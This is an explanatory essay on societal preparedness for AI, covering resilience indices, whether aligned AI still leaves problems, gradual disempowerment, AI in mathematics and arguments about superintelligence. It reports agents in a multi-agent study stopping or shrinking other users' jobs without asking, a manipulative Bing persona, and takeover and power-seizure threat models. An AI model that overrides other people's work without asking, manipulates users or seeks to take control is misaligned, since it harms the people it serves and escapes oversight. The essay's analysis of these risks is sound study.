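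Information for the first step can come from every stage of an AI system's life. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists and share test results before they release it. After release, companies can publish figures on how people use it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which expected AI tools for finding security holes to spread and so funded work to strengthen infrastructure against cyberattacks.

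The second step sometimes requires an invention, such as the airbag for car crashes. The third is often the slowest. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, the people who understand a threat may work in a laboratory, those who could fix it may work in a bank, and the attackers may live in another country. Bernardi and colleagues therefore name three requirements: a shared understanding of the problem, institutions with enough money and skill, and international coordination. Rapid AI progress makes all three harder to meet.

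### Absorbing shocks, changing institutions and capturing benefits

People use "preparedness" for three aims. The first is to absorb shocks by keeping essential services going in an emergency and recovering afterwards. The second is to change institutions so that the next shock does less harm. The third is to capture AI's benefits, for instance by helping hospitals and schools use it well. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation in general includes seizing opportunities, but their paper deals only with avoiding harm.

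The aims often support one another. Offline backups keep a hospital running during a cyberattack and also make it safer for the hospital to adopt AI. But the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* notes a tension in resilience research between preserving a system's structure and transforming it. If banks promptly refund every fraudulent payment, firms have less reason to change how they pay. A reform that made such fraud much harder might slow down every payment, annoy customers and cost the banks money long before it produced any savings.

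The conflict is sharper over jobs. Bengio and colleagues list unemployment insurance among the measures that absorb a shock to the labour market, and retraining among those that help it recover. Both work well if there are jobs for people to go to. If AI permanently does most of the work, they mainly postpone the question of how people will get an income without wages. But rebuilding the tax system for a permanent loss of jobs would be wasteful if the loss lasted only three years. Nobody yet knows whether to prepare for a temporary or a permanent loss, so a government has some reason to pay for retraining while drafting the larger tax reform.

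Restoring what existed before is sometimes the right response to harm from AI. If AI-made fakes mislead voters, Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning the election in extreme cases. Germany reran its 2021 federal election in parts of Berlin because of failures in the original vote. Most people would want a rerun to follow the existing rules, because the winner of a doubtful election should not be the one to write new rules.

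Capturing benefits can conflict with both of the other aims. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. It covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics, so good digital infrastructure raises a country's score. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports 2023 scores of about 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by contrast, treats widespread use of the internet and online banking as a sign of vulnerability, because a society that relies on them has more to lose in a cyberattack. Both approaches are reasonable, but a policy meant to improve preparedness could improve a country's result on one measure while worsening it on the other.

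There may also be a slower conflict, in which using AI erodes people's ability to adapt. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models workers who maintain this ability by searching, diagnosing faults and experimenting. When AI does these things for them, output rises now but the ability declines. If practice falls below a critical level, the ability collapses to a low level and stays there even if people stop using the AI. For example, an accounts office that let an AI agent handle every odd invoice for five years might find that nobody remembered how to spot a false one. The result is theoretical and depends on assuming that lost ability gets harder to rebuild the less of it remains. In the same model, AI that helps people explore strengthens that ability, so how the work is designed matters more than how much AI is used.

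The term "resilience" also has a political use. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that the term could become an empty buzzword that treats AI's arrival as inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. The phishing example partly supports this worry, since the firms and banks pay for defence and remedy whatever the developer does.

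### How one could measure preparedness

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, from September 2025, attempts to measure how well a country could withstand the risks of advanced AI. It was designed partly for AI developers, who might set stricter safeguards where a society is less able to cope. Since nobody can observe resilience directly, the framework breaks it into components and uses proxy indicators for each. A trial on Australia used public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks.

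| Component | What it covers | One indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5%, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| **Coping capacity** | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Hospitals that had trained for chemical or biological attacks in the past year | Two of six in a Queensland survey |
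| **Adaptive capacity** | Longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% in 2024 |

The third component includes transformative capacity, meaning lasting changes to whole systems, such as using AI to find and fix security holes across critical infrastructure. The trial led to several sensible suggestions, including larger medical stockpiles and a requirement, which Australia lacked, to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

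The Australian trial of the framework could not establish whether the country was prepared. The framework sets no target level of resilience, and the trial had no matching data for other countries, so a result like 15% looks bad, but it is unclear how much danger it implies. There is also no agreed way to weigh hospital beds against computer updates. The assessment describes one moment, while both AI and society keep changing. It leaves out loss of control because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to deal with it are still underdeveloped.

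Some of the indicators are weak proxies for what they are meant to measure. The number of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing software, represents the supply of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers are not security specialists. For one health-emergency plan, the evidence includes a grade of B− from "CLAUDE", apparently Anthropic's model. Few of the indicators concern AI. That is defensible, because a hospital needs backups whether a person or an AI wrote the attack, but the results may change little even after large changes in AI.

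A bigger worry is whether such scores predict anything. Much of the Australian health data came from the Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics and appeared in October 2019, just before COVID-19. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most published checks against the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared scores with deaths per person in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person (−0.55).

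The later result is somewhat reassuring, but even with a correlation of −0.55, the scores account for only about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A government that judged the index after six months would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that waited until the following summer. People can also learn what a preparedness index should contain from many past epidemics, but there has been no comparable AI emergency to learn from.

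Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from what a government must be able to do rather than from general conditions. They cite Britain, where influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 but pandemic planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. A government that prepares for the most likely disaster may therefore be poorly prepared for a different one.

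The method is to collect deliberately varied scenarios and ask, for every capability in each one, whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether there is a substitute. In the pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries was useful under most of the priorities a government might have. All but one of the rated capabilities usually needed preparation. The easiest step this suggests is to decide beforehand which institution will lead the response to each kind of crisis.

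This is more practical than a national score, because an official can act on a finding that nobody has the power to order a shutdown. But the full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, and the team rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. The team also measured what governments would need but didn't check what any government has, and an assessment of a real country would have to do both.

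### What is known about whether it works

Bengio and colleagues concluded in a February 2026 report that efforts to build resilience to AI were "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks were fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content were at an early stage. There was little evidence of how well most measures work against AI in particular, and the report's examples come from older dangers. Countries also cannot simply copy each other's programmes, because a media-literacy course, for example, may not suit a different language or school system.

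Lack of testing is a less serious problem for defences that do not depend on attackers making mistakes. The rule that a clerk must ring the supplier should work about as well whether a person or an AI wrote the letter, so experience with ordinary fraud is good evidence for it. That experience is misleading about training clerks to look for bad grammar, because AI models rarely make grammatical errors.

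Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown security holes, reportedly helped stop criminals from exploiting one in 2025, but attackers can use the same kind of tool to find holes and break in. Whether such tools make society safer depends on who gets them first and how fast defenders repair the holes they find. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain. They cite one study which finds that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

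Funding for this research is limited. Besides the British grants, Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, which pays for work such as public education and research on marking AI-made media. Testing also depends on data that companies and governments have only recently begun to collect, including reports of serious incidents.

Because there is so little direct evidence, some researchers have asked experts what they expect. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the results of a survey that Elon University ran between December 2025 and February 2026. The experts generally wanted institutions to act first. Most thought individual "grit" and adjusting after the event would not be enough. Their proposals included independent safety audits before release, a right to contest decisions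 made by algorithms, and areas of work where employers would ban AI.

The answers to the multiple-choice questions are less gloomy than the essays. As the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* shows, 53% expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Only 10% chose "very resilient". On timing, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years, and another 13% within ten to 20. (The executive summary wrongly gives 20 to 30 years for the second group.)

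These percentages do not represent experts in general. The centre invited a non-random sample of more than 4,000 people and let them pass the invitation on. Only 386 answered any part of the survey, and about 330 to 360 answered each question. Of the 269 who said where they lived, 62% were in North America. People who worry about AI may well have been more likely to reply. The essay question also asked "What actions must we take right now", which probably helps explain why so many respondents called for action.

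The survey asked about personal resilience, meaning how well people would adjust to AI in their daily lives. An expert could be optimistic about that and still expect hospitals and power grids to cope badly with an attack. A more detailed question covered eight aspects of personal resilience, such as emotional steadiness and the ability to change careers, but the centre left the answers out of its report.

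## Would well-behaved AI still need a prepared society?

Suppose the engineers succeed completely, so that every AI system reliably tries to do what it is meant to do. The case for preparing society anyway rests on three premises:

1. An aligned AI system serves somebody's intentions.
2. People's intentions conflict, and some people intend harm.
3. Uses of AI that are harmless one at a time can add up to a harm that nobody intended.

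If these premises are true, complete technical success would still leave serious problems. The fraudster's letter is a case of conflicting intentions, since the assistant wrote exactly what its user wanted. The firms that drop their human approvers because their competitors did show how individually harmless uses can add up to a serious problem. Either kind of problem is enough to support the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both or reject the premise about whose intentions alignment serves.

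The last step of the argument is also incomplete. A problem that remains after AI is aligned is a reason to prepare society only if preparation would reduce it and people can't leave it for later, better AI to solve.

### Whose intentions count

Some people reply that an AI which helps its user defraud a stranger was never aligned, because alignment properly defined means alignment with society. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung express this idea in terms of the group whose goals the AI shares. Members of that group can use the AI against anybody outside it, because the AI gives no weight to outsiders' interests. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it, and alignment no longer implies a risk of misuse.

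This argument is logically valid, but the wide definition makes alignment harder to achieve because the members of A disagree with one another. A supplier wants the payment agent to pay early and the firm wants it to pay late, so an agent that serves both needs a rule for weighing their interests. Großmann discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than with a fixed list of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but points out that somebody then has to define a fair process. Legislatures, courts and voters have been working on that for centuries. Under the wide definition, engineers therefore can't succeed without work that only those institutions can do.

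A second problem is that people's values may change. Großmann describes how AI systems can change the preferences people later use to judge them. If years of daily contact made people more willing to let AI agents decide things, an agent that made more and more of the decisions would look better aligned each year, and an engineer who measured alignment by asking the public would not detect the problem.

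Commercial incentives can also make it difficult to align AI with everyone. A firm that buys a payment agent wants it to serve the firm, and an agent that gave equal weight to the clerks' jobs might refuse to start work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that AI companies have an incentive to align their products with paying users. They also note that anyone who can retrain a model can use the same alignment techniques to replace society's goals with their own. A system aligned with everyone at release might therefore not stay that way.

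The wide definition is a reasonable ideal, but using it to show that alignment is enough makes the claim true by definition and leaves open the practical question of who has to do what. The rest of this section uses the narrower sense, in which an aligned AI does what its developer or user intends.

### Can better alignment make misuse worse?

Societies already have police and contract law to deal with conflict between people. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and banks have AI too, not just fraudsters. These are good reasons to expect conflicting intentions to do less harm than a list of possible crimes would suggest. They don't make the premise false, because each relies either on a safeguard that sometimes fails or on an institution that has to keep up with AI.

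Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that alignment techniques could make catastrophic misuse more likely. To carry out a long plan with an AI system, a person has to be able to steer it, and alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and steerable for people with good or bad plans. For example, representation engineering inserts patterns into a model's internal activity, which can make the model more honest or less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" introduced a method in which a model learns from feedback that another model gives according to written principles. The paper acknowledges that this method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

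How much an aligned AI helps someone with bad plans depends on the kind of alignment. A statically aligned system shares its owner's current goals, while a dynamically aligned one keeps sharing them as they change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator, whose plans will change many times. Static alignment is harder to abuse over a long campaign, but the system can become misaligned as soon as its owner's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not know which kind today's methods produce, and they want researchers to find out.

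Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is strong when it compares an aligned AI with one that has no alignment at all, since a model that ignored instructions would be useless to a fraudster. It is weaker as a guide to what to do next, because models already follow instructions well and what matters now is the effect of each further piece of work. Training that makes refusals harder to get around should reduce misuse, while training an agent to carry out a week-long order more faithfully could increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under attack, seems to avoid adding to the risk of misuse. Their argument concerns future systems that beat humans at virtually all intellectual work, and they call the whole matter necessarily speculative.

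According to the paper, three measures outside the model seem to reduce misuse without making an AI takeover more likely: slowing a race between developers, requiring independent assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. The paper argues that this is a reason to put more weight on such measures relative to narrow technical ones. It also argues that social conditions probably matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, since a society could do little about an AI already powerful enough to overrule it.

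### Harm without malfunction or malice

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting AI's dangers into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risks, which come from how AI changes incentives and relations between people, companies or states. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who take up the idea, give the example of armies that build autonomous weapons because each fears that the others will. Every weapon might do exactly what its commanders want, and the commanders might be acting only out of fear, so there would be no technical fault to fix and no culprit to stop. Only something like a treaty would help, because an army that stopped alone would still face armed rivals.

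One objection is that societies absorb such pressures all the time, and that people and institutions will decide how AI affects them, as they did with electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have called this the view of AI as a "normal technology". Großmann agrees that institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that many of them work only because certain things take effort. Officials running a public consultation can read every comment because few people bother to write one. If AI lets anybody send hundreds, the consultation fails, even though each comment is lawful and each agent did what its user asked.

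Feedback can make things worse. Großmann cites work on software that directs police patrols. If two districts have equal crime but one happens to have a few more recorded offences, the software sends officers there. They record more offences, so the software sends more officers. The records are accurate wherever the police go, but they give a badly wrong picture of how crime compares between the two districts.

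These examples are part of Großmann's larger argument that alignment is not well defined, that nobody could guarantee it if it were, and that it would not be enough if they could. For the second claim, he cites results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, but banks still use it every day, partly because engineers can restrict a program until they can check it.

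If he is right that general guarantees are unavailable, society should prepare because some systems will misbehave. That is a good reason, but it is separate from the argument in this section, which is about the case where no system misbehaves.

Only Großmann's last step bears on that supposition. He argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning a group of aligned systems need not be an aligned group. In one study he cites, teams of agents trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that none of the studies he relies on shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the bad behaviour could therefore come from flaws in the individual agents. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that today's safety training for individual models doesn't ensure good behaviour in groups.

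*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on groups. It tested up to five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users want things from one limited resource, usually with 20 runs per set-up. In one set-up, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The results below are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who was moved to make room got a new one.

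| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A night's computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| The calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

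Greed explains only some of the failures among groups of AI agents. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic task, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's agents often failed to book an urgent patient even though one of them had all the necessary information. By contrast, the GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times per run, and the group usually scored higher when they did.

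A few lines of instruction removed most of the harm. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, told the agents which code mattered most, or instructed the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day. This may be good news for technical safety, but the experimenters ran every agent and could instruct them all. Outside the laboratory, the agents competing for one clinic's appointments belong to strangers and come from different companies. The clinic can still set rules for its own calendar, but when nobody owns a resource, someone must first get the authority to make rules for it.

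### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to a whole civilisation and argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They use "alignment" more broadly than usual, to mean how far any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. By that measure, present societies are fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence.

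Consumer spending makes up about 70% of America's gross domestic product (GDP), and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because their work is useful. If AI does that work more cheaply, by default the money will no longer go to workers.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers now receive 100, two-thirds more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this mix of higher income and a smaller share relative disempowerment, and it would look like a boom. If output had only doubled, the same 10% share would give workers 20, a third of what they had. In the worst case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also bid up the price of land and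 energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Owning shares or receiving a state income could make up for lost wages, at least for a while.

Rising wages would not be very reassuring either, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

**Culture.** Ideas, habits and stories have always survived and spread through people. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful creeds could become. AI that writes, recommends and reads material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now slip into the same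 character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly through machines.

Governments need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which gives citizens some leverage. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their people and tend to pay less attention to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might come to resemble them. Norway is an exception among oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue if they are already strong when it happens.

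These three processes can reinforce one another. If people lose their wages to AI, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

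Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organised opposition, although societies have usually fought over great upheavals. How people respond to AI will also depend on what they believe about it. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of very advanced AI could rupture society before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a rupture a social singularity.

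This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, which would make resistance harder. But they don't estimate how much harder, so Jedlička has found a real weakness. His own argument is also limited, because it shows that history could take other paths but not that those paths would be better. A violent conflict over AI, for example, would hardly be an improvement.

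Gradual disempowerment is a plausible mechanism, but nobody can confirm it or rule it out without measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from capital and labour, and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In mathematics, AI has done what its developers asked and still upset the people around it. In September, a large team of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement from which the hypothesis follows. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in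 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Members of the Lean community confirmed that it passes, but nobody yet understands how it works. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the question together in about 2050.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked young mathematicians how they were coping. They received 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly American, and published the results on 29 October, before the Riemann proof. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months earlier. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that only 9% thought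 they were more likely to stay. About three-quarters expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could lead to tenure, and a similar share felt less motivated to do research. Radar Digital adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, although only 8% had decided to.

People chose whether to answer, and those who were upset were probably more likely to. The question behind the 70% figure, as Romero quotes it, asked about changes "over the last couple of months" and did not mention AI. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, reported that fewer young scientists in America were planning academic careers, amid changes in research funding and in policy towards international students. Worries about funding may therefore account for part of the 70%, but they can hardly account for the 81%, who were answering a question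 about AI. Nobody knows yet how many will leave.

The replies also contain a small example of structural risk. More than half of those who use AI in their research dislike doing so, yet DeepTech reports that over 60% pay for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind. Some respondents have stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague has an AI finish it first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still studying and came back with an AI-generated proof. Keeping quiet is sensible for each of them, but the field will learn more slowly if everyone does it.

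Older mathematicians protested as well. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a proxy for the real aim of understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work, and they say this raises serious questions of credit and plagiarism. The "misalignment" in the title is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, and they do not accuse the models of disobeying anyone.

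The petition had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). This is the kind of organised opposition that Jedlička finds missing from stories of gradual decline, although a petition does not by itself change what companies do.

Not everyone thinks there is much to oppose. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied on the same site that ideas of proof and understanding have changed before. Human mathematicians have already produced arguments thousands of pages long that no single person can fully absorb, and interpreting what an AI produces may also take many people. Daniel Litt, however, a mathematician quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost". Nguyen is right that a difficult proof can keep interpreters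 busy for years, but his precedent applies only if young people still train as interpreters, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that they will. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people in other occupations will also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it.

Technical work on alignment could have addressed part of the medallists' complaint. Developers could have trained their models to explain the main idea of a proof in ordinary language and to credit the work it builds on. Someone who defines alignment broadly could even say that a 17-million-line proof without an explanation was never what mathematicians wanted.

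Companies, not their models, choose which famous problems to attack and how quickly to announce the answers. Alignment would help the doctoral student even less. A well-behaved model that cited its sources fully would still solve her thesis problem before she did. If it also explained the solution well, it would take over some of the interpreting that Nguyen expects people to do. Developers could train a model to refuse problems that someone is already working on, but it would have to know about unpublished research, and the student's rivals could use a different model.

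Much of her difficulty arises because universities judge mathematicians largely by the theorems they publish. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession could no longer carry on in the old way even if AI progress stopped today. They want universities to rely less on papers in hiring and training, and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, where a person has to show understanding. They also propose research laboratories in which people think together and check what AI produces. Departments could begin this without any change to the models. These changes would give a good young mathematician a fairer chance at existing posts, but universities and governments would still have to decide how many posts to pay for.

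## Can everything except alignment wait?

A university could spend five years changing how it judges mathematicians, only for a much better AI to improve on the whole scheme in an afternoon. Some people think much the same about nearly every problem that well-behaved AI would leave behind. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at practically everything, and reason roughly as follows:

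1. A superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned.
2. A misaligned one will take control from humanity, so all other preparation will have been pointless.
3. An aligned one will solve humanity's other problems.
4. Alignment is therefore the only problem that deserves work now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the "all or nothing" view and argue against it. They mostly dispute the claim about an aligned superintelligence, but the claim about a misaligned one is also open to doubt.

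### People who argue this way

Several well-known people have defended parts of this argument, though usually not all of it. An early version appears in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for people or machines better equipped to answer them, while an answer about AI safety is worth far more if it comes early. But he also recommends strategic analysis and building a network of capable people and donors, so he doesn't think alignment is the only thing worth working on.

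DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave the optimistic half of the argument when he described the company's aim as to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". *Positive visions for AI* quotes this as an example of the ambitions AI companies started with.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, has come closer to the full argument. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, which presents MIRI's thinking, gives a reason to put alignment ahead of research on whether AI is conscious. People care about the suffering of minds in general, so an AI that shared their values would hopefully address that question too. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* sets unemployment aside on the more pessimistic grounds that an AI able to outcompete many workers might also be able to kill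 everyone.

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, are the best-known defenders of the claim about misaligned AI. Their book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

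Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclude that everyone should work on alignment. Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they think people could solve alignment with enough attempts, as people did with flight. But a failed attempt with a superintelligence may leave nobody to try again. Soares therefore wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

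In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding objects to how quickly some people move from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that technical safety research is the best response. Others who share that belief respond differently, such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Problems that arrive before the solution

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, although others dispute that pace. Such progress would bring what they call grand challenges, developments whose handling greatly affects the value of present and future lives. The table lists most of them, with the main reason each may be unable to wait.

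| Grand challenge | Example | Why waiting may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | A misaligned AI takes control from people. | It could happen before any aligned superintelligence exists. |
| **Destructive technologies** | Someone engineers a virus, or builds a swarm of insect-sized armed drones. | Weaker AI may be enough to develop them. |
| **Concentration of power** | A ruler replaces soldiers, who might refuse an order, with machines that won't. | A ruler could do this early and then control the superintelligence. |
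| **Damage to public reasoning** | AI argues skilfully for any falsehood that a client pays for. | AI may learn to persuade before it can help govern persuasion. |
| **Lasting lock-in of values** | A regime gives its AI officials permanent loyalty to its doctrine. | People may be unable to undo it. |
| **Competitive pressure** | Countries cut back on safety so as to grow faster than their rivals. | Rivals have less reason to agree once one of them is ahead. |
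| **Digital minds** | Companies train AI systems to deny being conscious, whether or not they are. | Early laws and habits may persist. |
| **Space** | One country seizes the most useful resources beyond Earth. | Countries may soon set precedents for ownership. |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also includes opportunities, such as wealth for everybody, and challenges nobody has foreseen. It is too long to serve as a plan, and they do not rank the challenges. Their conditions for whether a problem can wait are more useful.

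A problem can't be left for superintelligence to solve if the problem arrives first. Suppose a president uses capable but not yet superintelligent AI to run a loyal police force and seize a country. When superintelligence arrives, the president will control it and is unlikely to ask it to restore elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power this way before an AI could do so alone, because seizing power is easier for an AI with powerful human accomplices.

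The all-or-nothing argument would be stronger if superintelligence appeared suddenly. Ilya Sutskever founded a company to go straight to superintelligence without selling lesser products first, but he has become less attached to that idea. In a November 2025 interview quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, he said that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan". AI is already causing a problem for young mathematicians, before there is a superintelligence that could solve it.

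### Opportunities that close early

Other problems will come late, but the best chance to deal with them is now. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of rules for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones countries build later. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

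Precedent is a fairly weak reason to hurry, because a country with a superintelligence and a vast army of drones could ignore a treaty it signed when it was weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by arguing that if seizing resources in space clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

A better reason to start early is that some preparation takes time even with AI help. A superintelligence might draft a treaty in a second, but governments would still have to negotiate it and parliaments would have to vote on it. People also learn slowly, so a minister who has never thought about AI will struggle to catch up during a crisis, even with an excellent AI tutor. Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so decisions made well beforehand will largely determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives.

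People also need access to an aligned superintelligence to benefit from its advice. In March 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing and secrecy rules and train their staff before they urgently need such advice. Officials may still ignore good advice, as they sometimes do now when they choose advisers for loyalty.

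The kind of advice matters too. An AI adviser could flatter a politician or challenge a bad plan, and it could help with anything that served the politician's career or only with plans that served the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to obey both the American Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Engineers can train a model to follow an answer, but somebody has to choose that answer, preferably before a president gives such an order.

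Waiting is sometimes sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery, where AI may soon be much faster than today's methods. Suppose such an AI arrives in five years and finds a certain drug within another year. A manual search that would take ten years is a waste of money, but one that takes two years gives patients the drug four years earlier than the AI would. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that changes what people want, because both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in both fields.

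Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself. For instance, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to ask a superintelligence how to share out the stars.

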